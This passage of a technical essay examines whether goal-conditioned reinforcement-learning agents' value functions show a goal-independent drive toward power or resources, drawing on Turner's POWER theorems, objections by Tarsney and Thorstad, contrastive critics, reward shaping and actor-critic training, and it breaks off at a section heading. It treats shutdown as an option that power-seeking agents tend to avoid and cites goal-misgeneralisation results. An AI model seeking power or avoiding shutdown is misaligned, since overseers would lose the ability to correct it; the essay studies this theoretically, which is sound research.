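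High POWER doesn't guarantee that a state is usually worth visiting. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can move to a state from which it can reach three final destinations, or to a state from which it can reach only two of those three. The first state has the higher POWER, ¾ against ⅔. But moving there is the best choice only when the extra destination has the highest reward, which happens one time in three, and is a detour otherwise.

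### Junctions and centres

The effect of the discount is easier to see on a larger map. Suppose an agent moves one cell at a time through a maze on a square grid, and each cell has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. With a discount of 0.01, only the next step matters much. POWER is highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and a junction in a remote corner has about as much POWER as one in the middle. With a discount of 0.99, the cells with the highest POWER are near the centre of the maze, because no other cell is very far from there. A junction in a remote corner loses most of its advantage, since the best reward may be at the other end of the maze.

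The small bright patch that the high discount produces in the centre of a colour map may represent only a small gain for a far-sighted agent, because the colours usually run from the lowest value on the map to the highest, however close together those are. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can step from one state to another and back, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of the rewards. With a discount of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, that is 0.01 per step. In a maze where every cell is within seven steps of the centre, no cell's POWER can be more than 0.07 below the centre's.

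By contrast, the POWER of H and D on the small map differs by 0.5 at any discount, because an agent in D can never leave. For a patient agent that makes no mistakes, the goal-independent term can therefore be nearly flat over most of its world, with large differences only where a step is hard or impossible to undo. Running out of fuel in a desert or being shut down would be such a step.

### Which goals, and how often?

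The average depends on how often each goal occurs as well as on the map. If D is the goal with probability p and the other three goals are equally likely, H averages 0.9 × (1 − p) and D averages p. D therefore has the higher average when it is the goal more than about 47% of the time. If D is the only goal, H has a value of 0 and D has a POWER of 1, the highest possible. Turner and colleagues make the same observation about the terminal state in their own example, which has maximal POWER when the goal distribution is concentrated on that state.

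This is consistent with the symmetry result. Shuffling "the goal is always D" also produces "always A", "always B" and "always C", and H has more POWER than D in each of those. But an agent that trains only on D never encounters the shuffled versions. Its goal-independent term, averaged over its own training goals, would be higher at the dead end, D, than at the hub, H. If a researcher tested the agent with all four goals equally often, the average would change even though the agent had not.

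Tarsney shows that using a distribution that treats all outcomes alike isn't enough to avoid this. He considers agents whose goals are generated randomly, subject to only three conditions. No outcome is more likely than another to be a good one, no pattern of preferences is ruled out in advance, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He measures an agent's power by the lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery is a list of probabilities for the final outcomes.

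If one situation offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first. But Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations can predict such choices. In his counterexample with four outcomes, the first situation lets the agent rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other three with a probability of ⅓ each. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to ½, which leaves the others with ⅙ each.

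If three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0, the agent gets 1 in the first situation by ruling out the bad outcome. In the second, the bad outcome still has a probability of ⅙, so the agent gets ⅚. If only one outcome is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, the agent gets ⅓ in the first situation and ½ in the second. Both kinds of goal treat the outcomes impartially, since any of the four could be the exceptional one. Neither satisfies the second condition exactly, but distributions as close to them as we like do. So even an impartial average requires some knowledge of the goals, such as how many outcomes usually satisfy them.

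Tarsney thinks the gap matters less for an agent that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent's goals, having that power is at least as good for it as any other situation. On the map, S comes close to absolute power because it leads to all four terminal states, and its only disadvantage is the delay.

### Objections to averaging over all rewards

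Designers rarely choose an agent's objective at random, so an average over all rewards may have little to do with any real agent. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises this objection to the symmetry result. He argues that an agent maximises its own values, not a shuffled version of them. Suppose a man would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling his values among these four outcomes would make one of the crimes his favourite, but we learn almost nothing from this about how likely he was to become a criminal.

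Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledge that their "vote" gives every shuffled version the same weight, even though some are more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They reply that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't make harmful power-seeking worthwhile. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't show it, because it doesn't model how designers or training arrive at a reward.

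Thorstad's objection is strong against forecasts about an agent whose goal is unknown, but much weaker against the goal-independent term of an agent trained on many goals. That term averages over the goals the agent was given in training, weighted by how often it met each one, so it does not require the assumption that the agent's goals might easily have been different.

Averages over random rewards can also be useful, even though the rewards contain no information about what the designer wants. An agent that can no longer earn any of them has probably broken something. Turner's thesis includes a method that penalises an agent for changing its ability to complete a set of additional tasks. In his experiments, the agent avoided irreversible side effects and still did its intended job, even when the rewards for those tasks were random.

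Thorstad's second objection is about how the theorem counts states. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave, doing something harmless in each, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rewards make it best to go there. A defender of the theorem could accept this, but then designers could easily fix the danger by offering every agent a Dreamland. Or the defender could answer that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same. But then, Thorstad argues, we can't infer much from shutdown being a single state either.

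We can try this on the small map by replacing D with a thousand connected rooms. If each room gets its own independent reward between 0 and 1, the POWER of entering them is 1000/1001, compared with ½ for the old dead end and ¾ for H. If all the rooms share a single reward, POWER stays at ½. The number of rooms matters only if the goals distinguish between them. Thorstad has therefore found a real weakness in counting states, and it applies to any average that draws a separate reward for every state. The problem is smaller for an agent with a known set of goals, because extra rooms add no value if none of those goals depends on which room the agent is in.

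Others worry that the result is trivial. Tarsney reports that Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, warns against defining power in a way that guarantees its usefulness. If power is the ability to pursue one's ends at no cost, it is useful by definition. POWER isn't quite that trivial, since the detour shows that the state with more of it can be the wrong place to go. Tarsney adds that an agent may accept costs or risks to gain power, which doesn't follow from its willingness to take power for free. On the map, an agent that doesn't yet know its goal should prefer a 40% chance of reaching H and a 60% chance of getting nothing to the certainty of D (an expected value of 0.4 × 0.675 = 0.27, against 0.25).

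The worry has some basis, because a perfect agent's average value across goals rises whenever it gains an option that helps with some goals and hinders none. That is part of what it means to make no mistakes. Whether a large average can still be evidence of a drive is a separate question.

Gallow used decision theory to study agents whose desires are chosen at random. He found that rationality alone biases them towards certain choices, including ones that leave less to chance and ones that preserve their present desires. But according to Tarsney, he doesn't think power-seeking is among the goals such agents share. Thorstad, citing Gallow, adds that taking power away from humans could even close off options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

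An agent can also have many options without having power over other people. In Tarsney's example, friends are ordering a pizza, and each would go along with whatever anyone suggested. Each friend therefore has complete control over the toppings, and nobody has lost anything. Tarsney expects power to become at least partly competitive once agents want different things and won't defer to each other. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but their theorems cover only a single agent.

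Finally, no real agent is optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, therefore extends the analysis to a range of decision-makers, including optimal ones, random ones and ones that learn from their environment. According to Turner's thesis, agents tend to seek power under many decision-making procedures, and they do so in a larger proportion of settings when more power is at stake.

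The size of the average depends on how good the agent is. Turner and colleagues point out that it would be odd to conclude that you have the power to win the lottery just because there is a policy under which you buy the winning ticket. They therefore also define a version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows for each reward, rather than the best possible one.

In their example, an agent can go left to a state with two final destinations, or right to a state with three. But two of those three each require one particular action out of an enormous number, and an agent that explores at random will almost certainly never find them. With uniformly distributed rewards, a perfect agent has more POWER on the right, ¾ against ⅔. An agent that knows only the easy destination on the right has ½ there and ⅔ on the left, so it has more POWER on the left. Finding one of the two hidden actions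 would make the sides equal, and it would need to find both to have more POWER on the right.

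## What structure do networks trained on many goals learn?

The values so far were calculated exactly. A trained network estimates them, and its estimates can contain patterns that come from its design or training rather than from the world or the goals.

### Factorising the table

When Schaul and colleagues introduced universal value function approximators in 2015, they took advantage of repetition in the table of states by goals. Nearby goals have similar columns and nearby states have similar rows. They therefore looked for a short list of numbers u(s) for each state and another, v(g), for each goal, whose product approximately reproduces the value:

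V(s,g) ≈ u₁(s)v₁(g) + u₂(s)v₂(g) + … + uₙ(s)vₙ(g)

These lists are called embeddings, and n is the rank of the approximation. With 100 states and 100 goals, the full table has 10,000 entries, but a rank-3 approximation needs only 600 numbers.

Training then has two stages. The first computes the embeddings from the values alone, using a standard method for factorising tables. The second trains one network to predict a state's embedding from a description of the state, and another to do the same for goals, so that the agent can also handle goals that weren't in the table. In a small two-room world, this was about ten times as fast as training a network on the values directly. In the four-room maze, a network trained only on goals in three of the rooms could also guide an agent to goals in the fourth.

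Three factors were enough to reconstruct the maze's values for different goals. When Schaul and colleagues mapped each factor, the first appeared to separate the inside of the maze from its corners, and the other two together seemed to encode which room the agent was in. As they increased the rank, the quality of the resulting policy soon reached the optimum, while the error in the values kept falling.

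The small map shows how this can happen. Its best approximation with two factors gets every value of S, H and D right. When the goal is A, B or C, it values each of the three at ⅓, but the correct values are 1 for the goal and 0 for the other two. The agent still makes the correct move from S for all four goals. At H it can only guess, so this map needs more than two factors. A policy depends only on which option has the highest value, so a network can have large errors that never affect behaviour.

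### Is the first factor the goal average?

A factor that separates the inside of a maze from its corners seems very similar to the goal-independent term. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) notes that in a deterministic maze that gives reward only for reaching the goal, the best value of a state is γ^d, where d is the number of steps to the goal. Averaging γ^d over goals gives a measure of centrality, or how close a place is to all the others. In a corridor of five cells, where each cell is equally likely to be the goal and the discount is 0.9, the average is 0.88 for the middle cell and 0.82 for the end cells. The POWER maps of mazes were brightest in the middle for a similar reason.

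But the first factor need not equal the average. This is the best single factor for the small map, rescaled so that its weights on the four goals add up to 1:

| State | Goal average | First factor |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| H | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| A, B or C | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The factor puts D well below A, although their averages are equal. The two columns are still similar enough that a researcher who saw only a colour map might take them for the same thing. The factor is a weighted average, with a weight of 28% for each of A, B and C and 15% for D. The factorisation is fitted to reproduce as much of the table as possible, and the columns for A, B and C resemble one another, so a single factor does this best when it gives them more weight than D.

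Like learned successor features and their weights, the individual factors are not unique, so the "inside against corners" factor might have come out blended with the two room factors. The goal average stays the same however we mix the factors. It is the product of u(s) with the average goal embedding, so it generally draws on all of them.

### Values that behave like distances

Some later designs build distance into the network. If a network's output is minus the squared distance between the two embeddings, its average over goals has a simple form:

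average of −‖u(s) − v(g)‖² = −‖u(s) − v̄‖² − spread

Here v̄ is the average goal embedding. The spread is the average squared distance of the goal embeddings from v̄, and it is the same for every state. The goal-independent term is therefore exactly a measure of centrality, highest for the states whose embeddings lie closest to v̄.

An ordinary distance is the same in both directions, which suits a maze where the agent can retrace its steps. Schaul and colleagues suggested using a single network for both states and goals in such worlds. On the small map, however, the agent can move from H to A in one step but can't get back from A to H. A quasimetric allows for this because it is a distance that can differ with direction. It still obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

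A network that must output true distances to the goal can't simply add a bonus to one state's value for every goal. The bonus would also apply when that state is itself the goal, and the distance from a state to itself must be 0. The network could still overvalue a state by placing it too close to every other state.

A good estimate of distance doesn't necessarily tell the agent where to go. Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, give the example of an agent on an endless line that can step left or right and pays 1 for every step until it arrives. The value of its position depends only on the distance to the goal:

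V(s,g) = −(1 − γ^|s−g|)/(1 − γ)

If the network describes each goal only by its distance from the agent, a goal one step to the left and a goal one step to the right get the same description. The value is exactly right for both, but the description doesn't indicate which way to step. The same problem would occur at H on the small map if the description kept only the value, because goals A, B and C all have a value of 0.9 there.

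Hyeon and colleagues found something similar in agents trained on simulated tasks with cubes. The value network correctly gave higher values to states further along the best path. But a policy that used the value network's description of the goal succeeded much less often than one that learned its own, even when both received perfect intermediate goals. The critic, which estimates value, and the actor, which chooses actions, may therefore keep different information about the same goal, so a goal average computed from one doesn't necessarily describe the other.

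### What happens next and where to go

Schaul's factorisation gives each goal one embedding for the whole world. In *Bilinear Value Networks*, Hong, Yang and Agrawal (2022) argue that this is too restrictive for complex tasks, because the best direction to a goal may depend on which side of an obstacle the agent is on. They let the second factor depend on the state as well:

Q(s,a,g) = u(s,a)·v(s,g)

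The first factor is meant to capture what happens next, and the second where to go from the current state. This design learned faster than an undivided network on six of eight simulated robot-hand tasks.

Since u does not take the goal as input, it should be reusable for any goal. Hong and colleagues tested this by training a robot arm on goals in one part of its workspace, then on goals elsewhere. When they froze u and let only v adapt, the arm still did better than one with an undivided network, but its performance levelled off well below what it reached when both factors could adapt. They conclude that the network had not fully learned the separation, perhaps because it had too little data or because one factor can be rescaled against the other.

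The goals a network is trained on can shape even a part of it that doesn't take the goal as input. The goal-independent term here is u(s,a) multiplied by the average of v(s,g) over goals, so it differs from that part of the network, just as it differs from successor features.

### A model of the world in the values

Much of what a network can share between goals is knowledge of how the world works. Letcher and colleagues show how to extract that knowledge from an agent that has no explicit model of the world, only values. The value of an action has to agree with the values of the states it leads to:

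Q(s,a,g) = sum over next states s′ of P(s′|s,a) × [r(s′,g) + γV(s′,g)]

P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. In this convention, the reward comes on arrival at s′. Researchers usually take P as known and solve for the values. Letcher and colleagues instead take the values and rewards as given and solve for P, adjusting an initial guess until the two sides of the Bellman equation agree as closely as possible. They call this P-learning.

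One goal may not be enough to identify where an action leads. On the small map, A, B and C are all worth 0 when the goal is D, so the values for that goal can't show which of them a move from H leads to. With all four goals, each state has a different row of values, which identifies the destination. This works when each action has only one possible result. If results are random, the equation has to recover a list of probabilities, and the guarantee for a finite world requires at least as many goals as states. The map has six states and four goals, so the guarantee wouldn't apply. Where the values don't determine the answer, P-learning keeps whatever was in the initial guess.

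In practice, a few goals were often enough to recover the dynamics. In a four-room world, Letcher and colleagues recovered them almost perfectly from one goal when movement was deterministic, from four when there was wind, and from 20 when the agent was sometimes teleported. They also extracted a model from an agent that controlled a simulated arm and was trained on only four goals, all of them positions. Policies trained entirely inside that model were close to optimal at reaching particular speeds, although the original agent had never been trained on speed goals. In a task where a car must get up a hill, an agent trained on positions and an agent trained on speeds contained nearly the same model.

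This last result suggests that agents can share much of their structure across goals without sharing any preference. But the method needs the true rewards. If a critic included a bonus that wasn't among those rewards, P-learning would treat the bonus as part of a belief about where actions lead, and a preference for a state might then look like a mistake about the world.

### Where agents get stuck

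Mistakes in a learned value function can trap an agent. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, Dash (2026) studies this in small grid worlds. Dash fixes a goal and draws an arrow from every state to the state the agent would move to next. Every state has exactly one outgoing arrow and there are finitely many states, so following the arrows must eventually lead back to an earlier state. Each path therefore ends at the goal, at another state where the agent stays put, or in a loop. The last two are traps, and the states that lead into a trap form its basin.

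Dash trained 20 agents on an eight-by-eight grid that differed only in their random seed. On average they reached the goal from 44% of starting positions, but individual agents ranged from 26% to 67%. An agent usually did badly on a goal if it would step into it from at most half of the neighbouring cells. This rule caught 93% of the goals with low success, and 92% of the goals it flagged had low success. Agents failed to reach some other goals, even though they would have entered them from a neighbouring cell, because they got caught in a trap further away.

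For the goal-independent term, the interesting question is whether the same states trap the agent for many different goals. Dash's main measures don't show this, because they describe one goal at a time and give the size of the largest competing basin but not where the trap is. One could find out from the same arrows by counting, for each state, how many goals it is part of a trap for.

A small error that doesn't depend on the goal could produce such a pattern. Suppose the values in a long corridor are exact (0.9ⁿ for a cell n steps from the goal), except that one cell, X, is worth 0.1 too much for every goal. The agent always moves to the neighbouring cell with the higher value. If the goal is ten steps from X, the agent at X correctly steps towards it. From the next cell, going on is worth 0.9⁸ = 0.43 and going back is worth 0.9¹⁰ + 0.1 = 0.45, so the agent returns to X and moves between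 the two cells forever. The same happens for any goal at least nine steps from X, but the error does no harm for closer goals. If an agent's traps moved around from goal to goal, they would more likely come from errors in the goal-specific term. A trap that stayed in one place would suggest a goal-independent term, though we still wouldn't know whether that term was an accident of training or a drive.

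### An offset that training leaves free

In one common type of critic, the training loss allows a goal-independent term of any size. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, train the critic as a classifier that gives a score f(s,a,g) to each combination of state, action and goal. For a state and action from the agent's past, the critic compares one state that the agent later reached with others drawn at random from the data, and learns to score the reached state higher.

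One version uses the InfoNCE loss, which converts the scores of the B candidates into probabilities:

probability of candidate i = exp f(s,a,gᵢ) / [exp f(s,a,g₁) + … + exp f(s,a,g_B)]

The loss is low when the true candidate gets a high probability. Now add the same number k to all B scores. The numerator and the denominator are both multiplied by eᵏ, so the probabilities don't change and neither does the loss. Since k can be different for every state and action, there are many optimal critics, all of the form

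f(s,a,g) = log [ p(g|s,a) / (p(g) × c(s,a)) ]

Here p(g|s,a) is the discounted share of its future that the agent spends at g after taking action a in state s, averaged over the policies that produced the data. The term p(g) is the share of g among the random candidates, and c(s,a) can be any positive function of the state and action.

To pursue a goal, the agent takes the action with the highest score. The term p(g) is the same for every action, so it does no harm, but c(s,a) can differ between actions. Suppose that each move from S on the small map goes wrong one time in ten, so that an agent heading for H ends up in D and vice versa, and that the agent chose at random among A, B and C whenever it was in H. Counting from the next step, the shares are as follows, with c set to 0.1 for one action and 1 for the other:

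| Action at S | Share for A | Share for D | c | Share for A ÷ c | Share for D ÷ c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head for H | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Head for D | 0.03 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.9 |

When the goal is D, the agent should head for D, which gives nine times the share. But its scores rank the actions by the last column, so it heads for H. It does this for every goal, as an agent with a strong drive towards H would. Yet the InfoNCE loss is no higher than for a critic that gets all the choices right.

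If c depends only on the state, it doesn't affect the agent's choices at that state. But it still shifts the scores, so averaging them over goals to compare states would measure an arbitrary function. Even without this shift, averaging the raw scores is risky because they are logarithms, and a few nearly unreachable goals can dominate the result.

Eysenbach and colleagues avoid the problem in their main method by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each candidate. Adding a constant to the scores then changes the answers, so the loss fixes the offset. For the InfoNCE version they add a penalty, computed over random goals and multiplied by 0.01:

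(log [exp f(s,a,g₁) + … + exp f(s,a,g_B)])²

The penalty works by pushing c(s,a) toward a constant. For an optimal critic, the average of exp f over random goals is 1/c(s,a), because the shares p(g|s,a) add up to 1. The logarithm of this average is −log c(s,a), and its square is smallest when c is 1. The penalty uses a sum instead of an average, so c should settle near B, but this doesn't affect the agent's choices because B is the same for every action. The argument is only approximate because, as Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge, taking the logarithm of an average over a limited sample introduces a bias.

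The second remedy removes the offset by subtraction. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, define a calibrated score:

f̄(s,a,g) = f(s,a,g) − log (average of exp f(s,a,g′) over random goals g′)

In the example, the average for heading towards H is 1/0.1 = 10. Subtracting its logarithm from the score is the same as dividing the last two entries in that row by 10, which gives back the true shares of 0.27 and 0.10. For heading towards D, the average is 1, so nothing changes. The agent now makes the right choice for both goals. The correction is exact if the critic is optimal and the average runs over the same distribution of goals that supplied the random candidates. Li and colleagues use the calibrated score in their proof but keep the 2022 penalty in their program.

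### A goal-independent term that belongs there

Li and colleagues also found a case in which contrastive training removes a goal-independent quantity that the agent needs. Their robots can fall over or run into hazards, which ends the episode. Standard training uses only the states before the failure and rescales their shares to add up to 1, so an action that leads to a fall after ten steps can look as good as one that keeps the robot upright. The correct value is a product:

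Q(s,a,g) = Z(s,a) × p(g|s,a)

In this formula, p(g|s,a) is the rescaled share, and Z(s,a) is the discounted share of the future that comes before any failure. Z is the same for every goal. Li and colleagues trained a small extra network to estimate Z from whether the robot had failed, and added log Z to the score that the actor maximises. They also gave short, failed runs less weight when training the critic.

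Together, these changes increased both survival time and time at the goal in all twelve simulated tasks. In one task, a humanoid's average time at the goal rose from 22 to 266 steps out of a possible 1,000. In a test with smaller networks on the same task, adding log Z alone raised average time at the goal from 14 to 289 steps, while changing only the critic's training raised it to just 28. But the proportion of episodes in which the robots reached the goal at all fell in five of the twelve tasks.

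The useful term log Z(s,a) and the arbitrary term −log c(s,a) both enter the score as numbers that depend on the state and action but not on the goal. Telling them apart requires knowing how likely the robot is to fail.

The weight on log Z also matters, and according to the theory it should be exactly 1. When Li and colleagues raised it to 5, the robots generally survived longer, but the effect on reaching goals varied between tasks. Suppose that a risky action has a rescaled share of 0.6 and a Z of 0.7, and that a safe action has 0.3 and 1. With a weight of 1, the risky action scores 0.42 and the safe action 0.3, so the risky action is correct. With a weight of 5, the risky action scores only 0.6 × 0.7⁵ = 0.10 while the safe action still scores 0.3, so the robot chooses the safe action and spends less time at its goal than it could have.

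## Does a large goal-independent term show a drive?

Suppose a researcher has measured a trained agent's values for many states and goals, and has ruled out an arbitrary offset like the one in contrastive critics. The goal-independent term is large, and it is higher wherever the agent has more fuel. The argument that this agent has a drive towards fuel needs four premises:

1. The goal-independent term is large compared with the rest of the agent's value.
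2. It rises with resources or options.
3. It affects what the agent does.
4. Nothing but a drive explains it.

A researcher can establish the first two by measurement if they report which states and goals they averaged over. But a perfect agent on the small map satisfies both, so the conclusion has to depend on the other two.

### Cancellation

The perfect agent gets no bonus for visiting H, yet its average over goals is 0.425 higher for H than for D (0.675 against 0.25), so the fourth premise is false as stated.

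When the goal is D, H is worth 0 and D is worth 1, so the true difference is −1. The average contributes +0.425 to that difference, which means that the goal-specific term has to contribute −1.425. This is cancellation. (When the goal is A, B or C, H is ahead by 0.9 and the goal-specific term contributes +0.475. Three times 0.475 is 1.425, so its contributions average to zero over the goals, as they must.)

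Now take the agent with a private bonus of 0.5 for the step it spends in H:

| Value of H minus value of D | Perfect agent | Agent with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-independent term | +0.425 | +0.925 |
| Goal-specific term when the goal is D | −1.425 | −1.425 |
| Total when the goal is D | −1 | −0.5 |

The goal-specific term is the same for both agents. To cancel the larger average, it would have had to be −1.925.

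Cancellation can also fail when the average is exactly right. Suppose a network has learned only 80% of every goal-specific entry. Its averages over goals are still correct because the missing parts average to zero. But when the goal is D, it assigns H a value of 0.115 and A a value of 0.03, although both are worth nothing. Its goal in this case gives no reason to rank H above A, so the ranking is a small drive by the definition used here, even though the network's goal-independent term is identical to the perfect agent's.

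A drive would show up as learned value that exceeds correct value. A single excess means little, since every network has some error. The excess has to be larger in states with more resources, and this pattern has to hold across goals, including those for which the resources are useless.

Even a real drive produces an excess that varies by state and goal. The agent with the bonus overvalues H by 0.5 for all four goals. It overvalues S by 0.45 when the goal is A, B or C, but not at all when the goal is D, because it then goes straight to D and never collects the bonus. The 80% network instead overvalues H by 0.115 when the goal is D and undervalues it by 0.038 for the other goals. A network that overvalues every state by 0.5 has a large excess unrelated to resources.

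A defender of the argument can therefore replace "term" with "excess" throughout, but then someone has to know the correct values. In a small maze, a researcher can calculate them. For a robot, the researcher can compare the predicted value with the return that the agent goes on to collect. This would reveal the bonus at H, where the prediction for goal D is 0.5 and the return is 0. But an agent that makes good choices rarely visits H when its goal is D, so the researcher would have to put it there.

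A natural behavioural test is to put the agent where resources are useless. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes containing keys and chests and rewarded it for each chest it opened. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were worthless and the delay reduced its discounted return. Failed cancellation would produce this behaviour, but so would a habit of picking up every key in sight.

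### Values that behaviour leaves open

Two agents can behave identically for every goal and still have very different goal-independent terms. To see why, give each state s a fixed number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the following amount to the agent's reward whenever it moves from s to s′:

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this addition, potential-based shaping, never changes which policies are best. The proof is short. Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the discounted additions are

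[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and whatever is left at the far end shrinks to nothing because of the discount. The agent therefore loses Φ(s₀) whatever it does. For every goal and every policy,

new V(s,g) = V(s,g) − Φ(s)

and a policy that was best before is still best.

Now let Φ be the goal average itself, 0.8325 for S, 0.675 for H and 0.25 for the terminal states. The values at the first three states become:

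| State | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C | Goal D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | −0.0225 | −0.0225 | −0.0225 | 0.0675 |
| H | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 | −0.675 |
| D | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

Every row averages to zero, so the goal-independent term is zero. The agent still goes to H when the goal is A, B or C and to D when the goal is D. We can create a goal-independent term just as easily. If Φ is −10 times the amount of fuel, each unit of fuel adds 10 to the agent's value for every goal, but the agent treats fuel as it did before.

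The private bonus at H differs from a potential because the agent keeps it. With a potential of 0.5 at H and zero elsewhere, the agent gains 0.45 by moving from S to H but loses 0.5 when it leaves H. Discounted to S, that loss is 0.45, which cancels the gain. When D is eight steps away, the agent with the private bonus goes to H instead, while the agent with the potential still walks to D. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain intuitively that, without discounting, shaping must not reward cycles. An agent rewarded for picking up fuel but not penalized for putting it down could repeat both actions forever.

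Ng and colleagues also gave a partial converse, that only potential-based additions preserve the best policies. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that this converse assumes a certain completeness in the world's dynamics. The private bonus shows why some such condition is necessary. It is not a potential, yet it leaves the best first move unchanged for all four goals on the original map because D happens to be close.

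For agents with some randomness in their choices, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that an added reward leaves behaviour unchanged if and only if its own advantage under the best policy is zero. The advantage of an action is how much more it earns than the policy earns on average from the same state. If we count only the potential, going to H and going to D both earn 0 from S. If we count only the private bonus, going to H earns 0.45 and going to D earns 0, so the bonus should affect behaviour.

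An observer could detect this drive on the original map by counting mistakes, although agents with and without the bonus would behave the same there if they always took the highest-value move. Suppose the agent at S instead picks each move with a probability proportional to exp(Q/0.2), where Q is the value of the move. When the goal is D, the agent goes to H 1.1% of the time without the bonus and 9.5% of the time with it.

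Behaviour with some randomness still doesn't reveal the values themselves. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) considers agents that earn a little extra, weighted by λ, for being unpredictable. Choose any number v(s) for every state. Exactly one reward makes the observed policy π the best one and v its value function:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over next states)

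*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies, and mentions earlier findings that watching an agent in several tasks reduces the ambiguity. That helps less here, because the same Φ can be subtracted for all the tasks if they differ only in their goals.

Watching the agent learn does not necessarily help either. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compares an agent that receives the shaping reward with one that receives no shaping but starts with its action values raised by Φ. Their estimates differ by Φ throughout training, yet they make the same updates and, for a broad class of policies, behave indistinguishably.

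Researchers usually know the reward they trained an agent on, and that reward and a policy together determine the correct value of each state. If the reward includes shaping, the learned and correct values both fall by Φ(s), so the excess of the learned value over the correct one stays the same. Shaping therefore undermines inferences from the size of the goal-independent term, and any inference from behaviour to values, but the excess is still usable.

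The reply fails if the agent has acquired a potential of its own. In *Autonomous Shaping*, Konidaris and Barto (2005) built agents that practised on a series of related tasks, learned to predict intermediate rewards, and used the predictions to learn later tasks faster. Suppose an agent adds such predictions to its reward as a potential that is lower in states with more fuel. Its values would exceed the correct values for the original reward by an amount that rose with fuel under every goal, yet the agent would never sacrifice a goal for fuel. I see no good reason to call that a drive, so even this excess is weak evidence of one until we know that it affects action.

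### From the critic to the actor

If an agent takes the action with the highest Q(s,a,g), an offset that depends only on its current state doesn't affect its choice, but an excess at one of the next states can. For example, an excess of 0.5 at H adds 0.45 to the Q-value of the action that leads there from S.

Many agents use their value estimates only in training, not when they act. In an actor-critic design, the critic's estimates serve only to train the actor, and training makes an action more likely when its estimated advantage is positive. If the critic overvalues each state by b(s), whatever the goal, how much this error affects the actor depends on how the designers estimate the advantage.

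One way to estimate an action's advantage is to let the agent play to the end and subtract the critic's estimate for the starting state from the return. The error is then −b(s), which is on average the same for every action and so doesn't affect their ranking. Another way is to look one step ahead and use r + γV(s′) − V(s). The error is then γb(s′) − b(s), which is the shaping formula again. But the critic's error lacks shaping's guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The loss on leaving H applies equally to every move from H, and it isn't carried back to the decision at S, as it would be with true shaping, where the critic's value for H would already include it.

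Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, blends short and long estimates with a weight λ between 0 and 1. Working through the blend, the error along a path is

−b(s₀) + γ(1 − λ) × [b(s₁) + γλb(s₂) + (γλ)²b(s₃) + …]

An excess of 0.5 at H adds 0.45 to the advantage of going there from S when λ = 0, but only 0.0225 when λ = 0.95, a common choice. The same flaw in the critic can therefore affect the actor strongly or hardly at all, depending on λ.

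Actors and critics also tend to hold different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. An ideal actor only needs to distinguish parts it should accept from parts it should reject. A critic also needs to know how many parts are left, since each can earn a reward.

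In a set of video games, Garcin and colleagues compared PPO agents whose actor and critic shared a representation with agents that had a separate one for each. Separating the representations raised the critic's information about which states follow one another by 324% and lowered the actor's by 96%. Information about value rose in both, by 37% in the actor and 41% in the critic. A researcher might therefore be able to read value out of an actor, but that would not show that the actor uses it.

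Langosco and colleagues found an agent whose actor and critic had learned different mistaken goals. They trained it on levels of a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The critic had learned to value a location, while the actor had learned to move right, so inferring the agent's goal from its critic would have given the wrong answer.

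The critic still matters, because it can influence the actor. Garcin and colleagues found that a separate critic tends to bias the actor's updates in ways that make the critic's task easier, which affects what the agent explores and what data it learns from. The link is closer when the two share a network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the critic's training signal dominates, the shared features may become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy. An excess in the critic is therefore a reason to examine the actor, which is where evidence for the third premise has to come from.

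### A preference shared by every policy

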